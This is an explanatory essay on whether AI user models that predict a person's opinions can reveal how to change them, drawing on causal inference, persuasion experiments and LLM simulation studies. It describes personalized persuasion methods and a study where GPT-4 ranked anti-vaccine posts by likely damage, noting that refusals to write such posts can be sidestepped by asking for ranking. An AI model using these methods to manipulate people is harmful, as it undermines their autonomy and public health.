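# Predicting an individual's opinions versus knowing how to change them

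## Predicting an answer and causing it to change

A user model is any system that uses information about a particular person to predict what they think, say or do. Online shops and streaming services have long used narrow user models to guess what a customer will buy or watch next. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make much broader ones possible because they can take in almost anything a person has written and then answer almost any question as that person might. They already predict people's survey answers well. This raises the worry that a system that can predict what someone thinks might also be able to find the words that would change their mind.

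Predicting an opinion and predicting a change of opinion are different tasks, and a system could do very well at one while doing badly at the other. It is easy to infer one ability from the other without noticing.

User models vary greatly in how much they contain. *Towards a unified user modeling language for engineering human centered AI systems* (2025) describes a small one, a structured file of facts such as a user's age, native language and interests, which the software adds to a chatbot's instructions so that the replies suit the user. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built much richer ones. They collected two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 American adults, gave each person's material to a language model, and told the model to answer further questions as that person would. A language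 model instructed this way is a simulated respondent, which some researchers call a "digital twin".

A user model can predict what a person thinks now or what that person would think after hearing a given message. Some engineers who build conversational systems keep these two predictions separate in their designs. *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), for example, describes a chatbot with an estimate of the user's current internal state and a separate "transition model" of how that state changes from one turn to the next, given what the chatbot just did. A system that estimates the state well may not model the transitions well.

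In principle, asking a person is a simple way to check a prediction of their current opinion. It is harder to check a prediction of how a message would change that opinion, and explaining why requires some notation.

### The opinion nobody observes

Let i stand for a person and m for a message, which could be an advertisement, a newspaper column or a talk with a chatbot. Write Y_i(0) for person i's opinion without the message and Y_i(m) for the same person's opinion after it, both on a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favor). The persuasive effect of the message is the difference between a person's opinion after it and what that opinion would have been without it. For one person this is the individual effect:

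Y_i(m) − Y_i(0)

Statisticians call the two terms potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923 for farming trials, and Donald Rubin extended it in the 1970s to cause and effect in general.

The individual effect is the difference between a person's opinion after some influence and the opinion they would have held at the same moment without it. This can differ from the change in their opinion from before to after. Suppose a voter scores 40 on Monday, reads a column on Tuesday and scores 45 on Wednesday. The column had an effect of 5 points only if the voter would still have been at 40 on Wednesday without it. If the evening news would have moved the voter to 45 anyway, the column had no effect.

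A person either gets the message or does not, so researchers can measure only one of the two opinions that could result. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) stresses that the limit is logical and not merely statistical, so a larger sample or a longer questionnaire does not remove it.

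Anyone can find out what a light switch does by flicking it on and off, but Holland points out that this works only under two assumptions. The room must respond the same way whenever the switch is tried (temporal stability), and trying one position must not affect the result of trying the other (causal transience). Opinions fit neither assumption well, because they change with events and a person cannot unhear an argument. A researcher who tries one argument on a person and then another therefore learns how the second affects someone who has already heard the first. Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023) likewise note in *Causal quartets* that in all experiments that put a person through both conditions, their order affects the results.

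A copy of the person would solve the problem. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, describes hypothetical identical twins, only one of whom gets the treatment. If nothing except the treatment could make their outcomes differ, the difference is the treatment's effect on the individual. This is surely part of the appeal of the "digital twin", because a simulated respondent can receive the message in one run but not in another, with no memory carried over.

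In *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, Laudy (2026) works out which parts of this proposal can be tested. If a person heard the message, a researcher can compare their opinion afterward with the twin's. The researcher can't do the same for the twin's opinion without the message, because the person did hear it. So the researcher can easily subtract one of the twin's opinions from the other, but has no observed effect on the person to compare the result with.

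### What an experiment recovers

Researchers get around the problem by giving up on the single person. The average effect of a message is its persuasive effect averaged over a population, and a short piece of algebra makes it measurable:

average of [Y_i(m) − Y_i(0)] = average of Y_i(m) − average of Y_i(0)

To compute the left side, we need both opinions from every person. We can compute the right side from two different groups of people, measuring the average opinion after the message in one and the average opinion without it in the other.

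Measuring a message's effect requires comparing similar groups of people, one that gets the message and one that doesn't. People who choose to read a column in favor of a flat tax probably liked the flat tax more than others did to begin with, so comparing readers with non-readers mixes the column's effect with the reasons for reading it. A randomized experiment avoids this by choosing at random who gets the message. With enough people, the two groups will have nearly the same mix of prior views, and the difference between their average opinions afterward estimates the message's average effect.

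An average effect depends on the population being averaged. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) gives the example of Fox News, the conservative American television channel. The channel may strongly persuade people who watch it whenever their local cable package includes it, but have little effect on average in a population that also includes Democrats and Democratic-leaning voters.

Averages also hide effect variation, which is how much the effect of the same message differs between people. A message with an average effect of 5 points might move everyone by 5 points, move one person in ten by 50 points and the other nine not at all, or move half the population up by 20 points and the other half down by 10. Gelman and colleagues drew eight such patterns, all with the same average effect, to persuade researchers to stop treating the effect of something as a single number.

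How much this matters depends on the goal. Holland gives the example of a state education director who must pick one reading program for every first grader and rightly cares about the average. He writes that for someone concerned with a single case, the average may be irrelevant "no matter how carefully we estimate it". A politician with one television advertisement is in the director's position, while a chatbot in a private conversation could in principle be concerned with a single case.

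An experiment can also put limits on how much a message's effect varies from person to person, but it generally cannot determine the exact amount. Suppose that half of the people who hear no message score 40 and half score 60, and that the group that hears the message has the same split. The message may have moved nobody, or it may have moved everyone at 40 up to 60 and everyone at 60 down to 40. The data would be identical in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing how each person's opinion with the message pairs with the same person's opinion without it. Laudy shows that even a simulator that gets both groups exactly right cannot recover this pairing.

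Researchers can estimate average effects for narrower groups. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field, defines the conditional average effect as the average effect among people who share certain measured traits, such as renters under thirty. If these averages differ between groups, individual effects must vary. Equal averages may mean that the effect is uniform, or that the researcher divided people by the wrong trait. Gelman and colleagues note that, under some reasonable assumptions, estimating a difference in effects between groups takes 16 times as many people as estimating the overall effect.

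### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben each score 40 out of 100 on some policy, and a persuader has two arguments for it, one about cost and one about fairness. The table gives each person's opinion under each condition, with the individual effect in brackets. A real researcher couldn't fill it in, because they would observe only one of the three entries in each person's row.

| | No message | After the cost argument | After the fairness argument |
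|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 55 (+15) | 41 (+1) |
| Ben | 40 | 38 (−2) | 52 (+12) |
| Average | 40 | 46.5 (+6.5) | 46.5 (+6.5) |

A user model that predicts 40 for both Ana and Ben is perfectly accurate about their opinions on the policy, but it doesn't help a persuader decide which argument to use on whom. Using the cost argument on Ana and the fairness argument on Ben raises their combined score by 27 points, while swapping the arguments lowers it by one point.

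An experiment on a large population, half like Ana and half like Ben, would not help much either if the experimenter could not tell the two types apart. It would show an average effect of 6.5 points for each argument. A persuader who then used the same argument on everyone would gain 13 points per pair of people, less than half of what matching the argument to the person would gain.

If each argument instead moved every person by exactly 6.5 points, the user model would be just as accurate and the experiment would give the same averages, but telling Ana and Ben apart would no longer help. The value of knowing the individual therefore depends on how much an argument's effect varies from person to person, and neither the accuracy of the predictions nor the average effects measure that variation.

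The value of personal knowledge also depends on how effects vary between people. It helps a persuader choose a message only when the best message for one person is not the best for another. Suppose the cost argument moves Ana by 20 points and Ben by 6, while the fairness argument moves Ana by 10 and Ben not at all. A persuader with time for only one conversation should have it with Ana, but the cost argument is the better choice for both of them.

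The effects in the example are large. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021), a draft of a book on political persuasion experiments, puts the usual effect of an opinion column or video advertisement at roughly five percentage points. The example's user model is also simple, predicting only one number per person. A richer model might predict that Ana worries about her taxes and that Ben volunteers at a food bank, and a persuader might use that to make a decent guess about which message would work on each of them. The example proves that predicting an opinion accurately is not enough to choose a message. It doesn't show how often, with real people and richer models, accurate prediction and good message choice go together.

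### What a persuader might know

A persuader might know three kinds of things: the person's current opinion, which messages work on average, and which message works best on this person.

Knowing people's current opinions helps a campaign identify those who already agree and avoid helping its opponent's supporters to the polls. But a predicted position in the middle of the scale does not show that a message could change someone's mind. In *Political Campaigns and Big Data*, Nickerson and Rogers (2014) warn against a similar inference from the "support scores" that American campaigns give voters. Campaigns build these scores, which run from 0 to 100, by polling some voters and extrapolating to the rest. A score of 50 means that about half of the voters with that score support the candidate. Each of them may have strong views, but the campaign cannot tell which side they are on.

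Knowing which messages work on average takes experiments, or a good substitute for them. Evidence that a user model predicts opinions well is not evidence that it can identify those messages. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, distinguish a response, which is what someone says or does under some condition, from an effect, which is a contrast between responses under two conditions. Success with one does not establish success with the other. Coppock draws the distinction as a graph, with opinion on the vertical axis and the message on the horizontal. The starting height of a group's line is its current opinion, and the slope is the average effect of the message on that group. Two groups' lines can start far apart and still be parallel, which means the message has the same average effect on both.

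Knowing which message works best on a particular person would require knowing each message's effect on that person, which nobody can observe. The practical substitute is the average effect among people who are similar in the ways that matter. Campaigns use a crude version of this, which Nickerson and Rogers call "responsiveness scores", to predict how a voter will react to contact from the campaign. Analysts run randomized field experiments, look for types of voter who reacted more than others, and apply the pattern to the whole voter file. These scores are distinct from support scores and need separate data. Nickerson and Rogers say it is difficult to predict who will respond most to a particular message.

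In *What Campaigns Need to Know About the Difficulty of Persuading*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that targeting based on experimental results produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in one American state than targeting based on polls, past experience and intuition.

Knowing the average effect of a change is not enough to know how it affects each person. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, point out that a simulation might correctly predict that people take more risks when a choice is about losses, but fail to identify which people are most sensitive to that framing. Park and colleagues scored their simulated respondents' survey answers person by person, but for experiments they compared only average effects across the population, because the fundamental problem of causal inference left them no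 individual effects to score against.

There are three views on how much a good model of someone's opinions helps a persuader find a message that would change that person's mind. The first is that it helps, because a model that can predict a person's answers on many subjects must have captured the beliefs and values behind them, and can use those to work out what would persuade the person. The second is that prediction leaves the causes unknown, because many explanations of why a person holds an opinion fit the same answers equally well but imply different ways to change it. The third is that people differ too little in what persuades them for personal knowledge to matter much, which would explain why persuaders have so far gained little from tailoring messages to information about each person.

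## The case that a good model of a person shows how to move them

In everyday life, someone who has worked with a colleague for years can usually guess what the colleague will think of a proposal and how best to pitch it. Sandra Matz, who studies digital data and behavior at Columbia Business School, gives a similar example in her book *Mindmasters* (2025). She grew up in a German village of about 500 people, where the neighbors knew enough about her to give good advice and also to meddle. She argues that companies with access to people's digital traces are now in the same position. The book's subtitle, *The Data-Driven Science of Predicting and Changing Human Behavior*, describes predicting and changing behavior as a single science.

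Matz calls the method psychological targeting. The persuader infers a person's traits from things like posts, purchases and music choices, then picks a message to suit those traits. A holiday advertisement might show an extravert a crowded beach party and an introvert an empty cove. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Jacob Teeny and colleagues argue that language models make this cheap, because the main expense used to be writing a separate version for every kind of reader. In their trials, messages that ChatGPT had matched to readers were more persuasive than unmatched ones.

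Teeny, a marketing researcher at Northwestern University, led a 2021 review, *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*, that describes several ways matching a message to its reader could make it more persuasive. One is that a matched message may feel more relevant, so the reader thinks about it harder. That helps if the arguments are good but can backfire if they are weak. When another team's trial of political messages found no clear gain from personalization, Teeny and Matz replied in a 2024 letter that researchers should ask when generative AI can enhance personalized persuasion, not if it can.

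The historian Yuval Noah Harari made a much broader claim in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2020. He said that biological knowledge multiplied by computing power multiplied by data equals the ability to hack humans. He argued that a system with enough of all three would understand people better than they understand themselves, and could therefore predict their decisions and manipulate them. The step from understanding people to manipulating them is in dispute. Harari offers little to support it, but language models make it possible to spell out how it might work.

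### Simulate and choose

A user model takes in information about a person and a question, and predicts the person's answer. A persuader can add an argument to the input and see how the prediction changes. For example, the persuader can predict Ana's opinion of a policy after she reads an argument about its cost, and again after she reads one about its fairness. The persuader can then send Ana the argument whose predicted answer is closer to the one the persuader wants.

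As before, Y_i(m) is person i's opinion after message m. Let x_i be all the data the persuader has about that person, and let f(x_i, m) be the user model's prediction of Y_i(m). The persuader computes f(x_i, m) for many messages and sends the one with the highest value.

This gets around part of the difficulty about unobserved opinions. The persuasive effect of a message on Ana is Y_i(m) − Y_i(0), and nobody can observe both terms. But Y_i(0), her opinion without any message, is the same number whichever message the persuader is considering. Subtracting it from every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged. A persuader who only wants the best message for Ana can therefore rank the predicted opinions directly and never estimate an effect at all. (The effect still matters to a persuader who must decide whether Ana is worth contacting.)

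Simulation also has practical advantages over testing messages on people. Because the simulated Ana starts fresh every time, a language model can write a thousand candidate messages, try each one on her, and rewrite the ones that do best. The persuader doesn't need a theory of why a message works or a list of personality traits to match it to.

The user model in the example of Ana and Ben predicted 40 for both of them and was no help in choosing an argument because it took no messages as input. If a model correctly predicts what Ana will think after each of a thousand messages, it contains all the causal information the persuader needs about those messages, whether or not it understands her.

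The argument therefore depends on whether the predictions stay accurate for messages that the persuader chooses. Most tests of user models instead measure how well a model predicts what people say when nobody is trying to influence them. Simulated respondents can do well on these tests and still produce large errors in predicting the effects of messages.

Companies that want to replace experiments with simulations have had to state what this assumes. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* sets out two assumptions for replacing randomized trials in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. The first, surrogacy, is that the language model's prediction captures everything about the change that matters for how people respond. The second, comparability, is that the relationship between predictions and real outcomes is the same in the new experiment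 as in the past experiments used to calibrate the model. The paper adds that people often rely on surrogacy without stating it, and that few check it.

A persuader who searches hard puts particular strain on comparability. Suppose a model's errors are random, some too high and some too low. The message with the highest predicted score out of a thousand is likely to be a good message, but it's also likely to be one that the model overrates. A simple calculation shows how much this costs. If true effects and predictions both follow bell curves, and the candidates are independent of one another, then

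expected gain from choosing = r × s × k

Here the gain is the improvement over a message picked at random, r is the correlation between predicted and true effects, s is the standard deviation of the true effects, and k depends only on the number of candidate messages. The value of k is about 1.5 for ten candidates, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. With a hundred candidates and a standard deviation of one percentage point, a perfect model gives a gain of 2.5 points, and a model with a correlation of 0.4 gives a gain of one point.

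The formula implies that even a mediocre model is useful, because the gain is positive whenever the correlation r is positive. It also implies that trying more candidates soon adds little, since going from a hundred to a thousand raises the gain by less than a third. But the formula assumes that r stays the same however far the search goes. A program that keeps rewriting a message to improve a simulated respondent's reaction may end up with text quite unlike anything people have written to each other, and there is no particular reason to expect the model to be accurate about such text.

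### What a model could learn about causes from text

It is not obvious why a language model should be able to predict the effects of messages. Developers first train it to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text that people have already written, and it never tests an argument on anyone during this stage.

But a lot of what people wrote consists of arguments followed by reactions to them. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion, other users try to talk them out of it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changed their mind. Advice columns, parliamentary debates, novels, sales manuals and the comments under news articles also contain arguments and reactions, in a less orderly form. To predict the next words in such a text, a model has to predict how this kind of person responds to that kind of argument. The training text also includes reports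 of experiments in which researchers assigned messages at random and recorded the results.

Outside the experiments, however, people choose their arguments for a reason. A charity's fundraiser might send blunt letters to loyal donors and polite ones to strangers. A model trained on the letters and replies could then wrongly learn that bluntness brings in money. If the text also shows which donors are loyal, and each group received some letters of both kinds, the model can avoid this error by comparing blunt and polite letters within each group. It can't make that comparison if only the fundraiser knew who was loyal. A model can therefore learn the effects of arguments from text to the extent that the text also records what led people to choose them.

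Passive training could also help by teaching a system how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system that has only watched others could learn how to discover causes. In their simplest setup, an artificial agent faced a few variables connected by hidden causal links. It could first change variables one at a time and observe the effects on the rest. Then it received a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible. The researchers trained the agent only to imitate an expert's recorded moves. They left certain causal links out of all the training examples, then tested the agent on problems where those links mattered. The agent found and used those links. It had learned to experiment first and then pursue the goal, and this procedure carried over to causes it had never seen.

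A language model given a few worked examples in its instructions could also apply such strategies to new problems when the examples came with explanations and reasoning. Explanations made a large difference in some of the other experiments too. In one, two features always occurred together in the training data, so the data alone could not show which one mattered, but explanations let the agent work it out. In ordinary text, people often explain why they did something or why it worked.

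But the result depends on the agent being able to intervene when it is tested. This fits a chatbot in conversation better than it fits the simulate-and-choose procedure. A chatbot can ask Ana what bothers her about the policy, try an argument, see how she takes it and adjust, while a persuader who has to settle on one message in advance can't. So the work of Lampinen and colleagues supports the idea that a language model could learn how to move someone while talking to them, which is different from having a model of the person that already shows how.

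In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt asked what an agent that already performs well must have learned. Their agent makes decisions whose payoff depends on its surroundings, and it is told whenever someone changes those surroundings, for example by fixing one variable at a new value. Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent keeps making nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of such changes, it must have learned an approximately correct causal model of the variables that affect its payoff. The model must be more accurate the closer the agent's decisions are to optimal. The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's behavior by gradually varying the mixture of changes, finding the exact point at which the agent switches from one decision to another, and calculating from that point what the agent must be assuming about causes.

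The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings on which the payoff depends, such as taking an umbrella, which has no influence on the rain. It doesn't cover persuasion, because a message works by changing what is in the other person's mind. So the theorem doesn't give the first view what it requires, even though a persuader's messages are changes to a person's surroundings.

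Richens, Everitt and two colleagues removed that restriction in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They considered agents whose actions change their environment, and proved that any such agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict how the environment responds to its actions. The more steps the goals require, the more accurate those predictions have to be. The proof assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed and that every state can be reached from every other. People don't meet the second condition, because nobody can go back to not having heard an argument. The result also doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate outcome, such as a persuader with a single message to send.

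If a system reliably moved all sorts of people in all sorts of circumstances, both theorems would give some reason to think it had learned what moves people. They give no reason to think that a system that predicts survey answers can reliably move people. Evidence for that has to come from comparing a model's predictions with the results of real experiments.

### Seventy experiments

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, Nature, July 2026) makes a comparison of this kind. It uses 70 survey experiments from the United States, which together had 119,330 participants and measured 469 effects. All of the experiments used nationally representative samples, and the researchers registered their plans before gathering the data, which makes it harder to report only the results that worked.

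The team then reran the experiments on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They described a hypothetical American to the model, showed it the text that participants in one condition had read, and asked it to answer the survey question as that person would. After repeating this for a representative range of people, they averaged the simulated answers in each condition and subtracted one average from another, as researchers do with real participants' answers.

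The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, the working paper that preceded the Nature article. The working paper used a slightly different archive, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. At 0.85, the predictions account for about 72 percent of the variation in the real effects. In the published study, GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people the researchers had asked to guess the results.

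To check whether the experiments' results were simply in GPT-4's training data, the researchers looked separately at studies that nobody had published or posted by the data's cutoff date. The correlation for those studies remained high, at 0.90 in the working paper. Several prominent open-weight models also did well. Memory of the published results therefore can't be the main explanation, and GPT-4 must have learned something more general about how Americans respond to the kinds of text that social scientists show them.

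GPT-4 did much worse at predicting the size of the effects than their order. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who was not part of the team, notes in a commentary on the study that the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones. Such predictions would badly mislead a researcher who wants to know whether the difference between two messages will be tiny or substantial. This matters less for the simulate-and-choose procedure. If a model doubles every effect, the best message still ranks first, and dividing by two corrects the sizes.

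The choice of experiments matters more. The 70 experiments covered many subjects, and some treatments have bigger effects than others, so a forecaster could earn a high correlation across the archive partly by telling the strong experiments from the weak ones. A persuader has a harder problem, because the goal is fixed and the candidate messages may all be fairly similar. Megastudies come closer to this situation because they test many interventions at the same time against the same outcome, for instance twenty ways of encouraging people to get a flu shot. Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 15 megastudies with 606 effects and found lower correlations there than in the main archive. The predictions were still about as good as the pooled forecasts of experts, so GPT-4 would have given a persuader roughly the equivalent of an expert panel at almost no cost, though experts are not especially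 good at this task.

The researchers also tested a malicious use of the simulate-and-choose procedure, in which GPT-4 had to identify the social media posts most likely to lower people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. The model only had to choose among the messages, not write them. As Bickley explains, a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages may still help someone who already has a collection of them find the most damaging ones to spread.

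Other comparisons point the same way. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts from two models and 119 human experts of the findings of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The experts' pooled forecasts had a correlation of 0.87 with the results, compared with 0.89 for GPT-4 and only 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. This was one experiment, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the gap between two successive models is striking. Current models are several generations past GPT-4 and are very likely better at this.

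Survey experiments measure what people say right after reading something, but there is also some evidence on behavior. *The AI interviewer*, a study of language models that conduct interviews, summarizes work by Chen and colleagues on an automated system that predicts the outcomes of field experiments in economics. The system was about 78 percent accurate across 276 experiments. It was less accurate on complex social issues, where a political persuader would most want it to work.

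Developers can also train models specifically to predict how people respond in experiments. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model on the individual responses of participants in 210 past experiments. The resulting model predicted answers in new experiments better than the original had. Even if ordinary writing is a poor guide to causes, a persuader can also train a model on the results of randomized experiments, and a company that runs thousands of experiments on its own users has more of these results than any university.

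### One ranking for everyone

All of this is good evidence that language models can predict which messages work on average. The first view claims something further, that a model of Ana shows what will move Ana. We can write the effect of a message on one person as the sum of two parts:

individual effect = average effect + personal deviation

The personal deviation is how much more or less the message moves this person than people on average. Across the population, the deviations average to zero. In the example of Ana and Ben, each argument has an average effect of 6.5 points. The deviations for the cost argument are +8.5 for Ana and −8.5 for Ben, and those for the fairness argument are −5.5 for Ana and +5.5 for Ben.

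Ashokkumar and colleagues compared predicted and real averages. A model could match every average in their archive perfectly and still predict that no person's response to any message would differ from the average. It would score the two arguments equally for both Ana and Ben, and given a thousand messages, it would recommend the same one for everybody. Such a model would help the persuader a good deal, but the file on each person would add nothing.

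According to Bickley, GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups, with some differences in accuracy that favored white and Republican samples. The researchers also noted that the effects in their archive varied little from group to group. If a message moves women and men by the same amount, a forecaster who ignores sex will be equally accurate for both. We therefore can't infer from GPT-4's high accuracy within each group whether it could have predicted a difference between them.

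Models have done less well in tests of interactions, which are effects that depend on another factor. If an argument about cost works on Ana but not on Ben, for example, there is an interaction between the message and the person. *The AI interviewer* reports that when Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants, the model reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions. Part of that gap may come from the original experiments. Interactions are harder to estimate than main effects in human participants too, so some of the original findings were probably wrong.

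Defenders of the first view can reasonably reply that the simulated Americans in the Nature study were little more than lists of demographic traits. An argument may work on Ana for reasons that have nothing to do with her age, sex or party. She may worry about her taxes because her father's business failed. A user model built from a two-hour interview or years of messages might include that fact, which a comparison between demographic groups would not reveal. The small differences between groups in the archive are equally compatible with large differences between individuals and with almost none.

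An experiment could measure how much a rich user model adds to persuasion without observing a message's effect on any one person. Researchers would randomly divide people into two groups. Everyone in the first group would get the single message that works best on average, while each person in the second would get the message the user model picks for them. The difference between the groups' average opinions afterward would be the effect of using personal information. The averages would be about the same if people hardly differ in what moves them, or if the model can't predict how they differ.

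## The case that predicting opinions leaves the causes unknown

Suppose the file on Ana does include her father's failed business. It also shows that she worries about her taxes, that she subscribes to a conservative newspaper, and that nearly all her friends oppose the policy. Each of these facts helps a user model predict her score of 40, but the file doesn't show which ones cause her opinion. An argument about cost may raise her score if worry about taxes keeps it down, but it may have no effect if she holds the opinion mainly because her friends do.

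Suppose 80 percent of the newspaper's subscribers oppose the policy, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. The newspaper may have turned its readers against the policy, or people who already opposed it may have chosen a newspaper they agreed with. A model that predicts opposition from subscription will be equally accurate either way. But a persuader who got subscribers to cancel would reduce opposition only if the newspaper had caused it. To find out whether it did, someone has to change who reads the newspaper and see whether opinions change too. Such a change from outside is called an intervention, and on the view that prediction leaves the causes unknown, even a very complete record of what people think cannot replace one.

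In *To Explain or to Predict?*, the statistician Galit Shmueli (2010) distinguishes explanatory modeling, which uses data to test causal claims, from predictive modeling, which uses data to forecast new observations. Someone building a predictive model can use anything associated with the outcome, without working out what causes what, as long as the data are good and will be available when the forecast is due. One of her examples is whether health insurance leads people to see the doctor more. Sick people may be more inclined to buy insurance, and they also need more appointments, so a study that leaves out people's true health can get the effect of insurance wrong. Someone who only wants to forecast appointments can still use insurance as a predictor.

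Shmueli thinks prediction can help researchers find causes. Predictive models can reveal patterns nobody had thought of, and these may suggest new causal hypotheses. A user model might therefore give a persuader a good list of things to try on Ana, but the persuader would still have to find out which of them work.

In *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021) add a distinction between studying a situation as it is and studying what happens when someone changes it. Forecasting how similar people will answer a survey next month involves no change. Predicting the result of a change that nobody has tried requires both accurate forecasts and knowledge of causes. They call this integrative modeling, and Watts's Computational Social Science Lab describes it as rare in the field. A persuader needs it to choose a new message for Ana,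 but most tests of user models only compare predicted survey answers with real ones.

### Why accuracy scores miss the effects of messages

A model could score almost perfectly on such tests without using the messages at all, because the effects of messages are small compared with the differences between people.

Suppose that people's opinions on a policy, before any message, have a standard deviation of 30 points on the 0 to 100 scale. Their variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is 900. A random half of the people then get a message that raises opinions by 5 points on average, and individual effects have a standard deviation of 3 points around that average. Person i's opinion is now

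Y_i(0) + D_i × (5 + v_i)

where D_i is 1 for people who got the message and 0 for everyone else, and v_i is the personal deviation. The variance of these opinions is

900 + 0.25 × 25 + 0.5 × 9 = 900 + 6.25 + 4.5 = 910.75

The average effect separates the two halves by 5 points, so each half is 2.5 points from the overall average. This contributes 2.5 squared, or 6.25, to the variance, which is 0.7 percent of the total. The personal deviations have a variance of 9 but affect only the half who got the message, so they add 4.5, or 0.5 percent.

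A user model that perfectly predicted the opinion each person would hold without the message, but ignored the message, would account for 98.8 percent of the variation in opinions, a correlation of 0.994. That is very high for social science, but the model would not help anyone decide whether to send the message, or to whom.

The calculation assumes that people receive the message at random, that nobody starts so close to 0 or 100 that the scale limits the effect, and that the personal deviations are unrelated to people's starting opinions. Dropping the assumption about deviations would change how the variance is divided, but not the conclusion. The model would still make no error for half the people and a typical error of about 6 points for the rest, which is small next to a spread of 30. A much stronger message, with an average effect of 30 points, would account for about a fifth of the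 variance, but political messages rarely have effects close to that size.

Real user models are far less accurate than the one in the example, which makes effects even harder to notice. If a model accounts for half of the variation in opinions, learning everything about this message would raise that to about 51 percent. Adding one more trait that correlates with the opinion might raise it by as much.

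Leaving out a real cause can improve a model's predictions. Shmueli explains that estimating a cause's effect from limited data adds error, which can outweigh the benefit of including the cause. Suppose a researcher knows nothing about the people in the example except who got the message. With n people in the study, estimating the message's effect adds about 900/n to the average squared error of predictions for new people, while ignoring the message adds 6.25. The two are equal when n is 144, so in a smaller study the researcher would predict better by assuming the message has no effect. A developer who cares only about predictive accuracy therefore has little reason to estimate effects correctly and sometimes has a reason to leave them out.

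A persuader has the opposite priorities. The average effect may account for only 0.7 percent of the variance, but it is the reason for sending the message. Knowing how each person's effect differs from the average is useful too. A persuader who can reach only half of the population and picks people at random will move them by 5 points on average. Picking the half with the largest individual effects would raise this to 7.4 points, if the effects follow a bell curve.

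An accurate user model may of course predict effects well too. Its accuracy just isn't much evidence that it does.

### Who hears an argument, and who says it worked

A language model might learn about the effects of arguments from the many arguments and reactions in its training text. But outside experiments, nobody assigns arguments to listeners at random. *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* points out that in advertising, canvassing and conversation, it is hard to separate the influence of a persuader's gender, race or party from the setting, the persuader's relationship with the listener and the listener's biases. The effect of the choice of argument is also hard to separate from these factors.

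Suppose 200 people post their opinions on a forum like ChangeMyView, and half are open-minded and half are stubborn. The open-minded people explain their reasoning, which attracts replies full of evidence. The stubborn people mostly attract moral appeals. Suppose also that evidence and moral appeals work equally well, each changing the minds of 30 percent of open-minded people and 5 percent of stubborn people. The table shows how many people would change their minds.

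| | Replies with evidence | Replies with moral appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Open-minded people | 24 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| Stubborn people | 1 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| Everyone | 25 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

In the bottom row, evidence appears two and a half times as persuasive as moral appeals. A model that learned this would correctly predict the outcomes of new discussions on the forum, because open-minded people would still tend to be the ones who receive evidence. But a persuader who relied on this model and sent everyone evidence would change 17.5 percent of minds, the same percentage as if they had sent everyone moral appeals.

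As with the charity fundraiser's letters, the model can avoid this mistake only if the text reveals the hidden difference, in this case who is open-minded. A rich user model would help because it would contain more of the reasons why different people hear different arguments.

People also don't always admit that they have changed their minds. Suppose a polite argument and a rude one each convince 20 people out of 100. If half of those convinced by the polite argument say so, but only one in ten of those convinced by the rude one do, the text will contain ten successes for politeness and two for rudeness. Comparing similar people doesn't solve this problem, because the missing information is about the outcome. Praise for an argument is a poor substitute for that information. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* notes that people often like the messages that persuade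 them, but that making a message more likable doesn't necessarily make it change attitudes.

A randomized experiment deals with both problems. The researcher decides who hears which argument, then asks everyone for their opinion, including people who would otherwise have kept quiet.

### Customers and students

Business offers some of the best evidence on whether predicting outcomes helps to predict the effects of an intervention. Many companies use models to identify the customers most likely to leave, then send them an offer. This makes sense only if the customers most likely to leave are also the ones an offer is most likely to persuade to stay.

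Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, tested that assumption with two field experiments. A membership organization in North America included a gift with some renewal letters, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up their accounts. She used the results to estimate which kinds of customers responded to the offers, then compared two ways of choosing whom to contact. The American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"* reports that choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer, rather than by their risk of leaving, reduced the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, contacting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave. The comparison was a simulation using data from the experiments, as Grewal notes in *Ascarza's "Retention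 Futility" Wins 2018 Award* (2019), so the companies did not try the two policies side by side.

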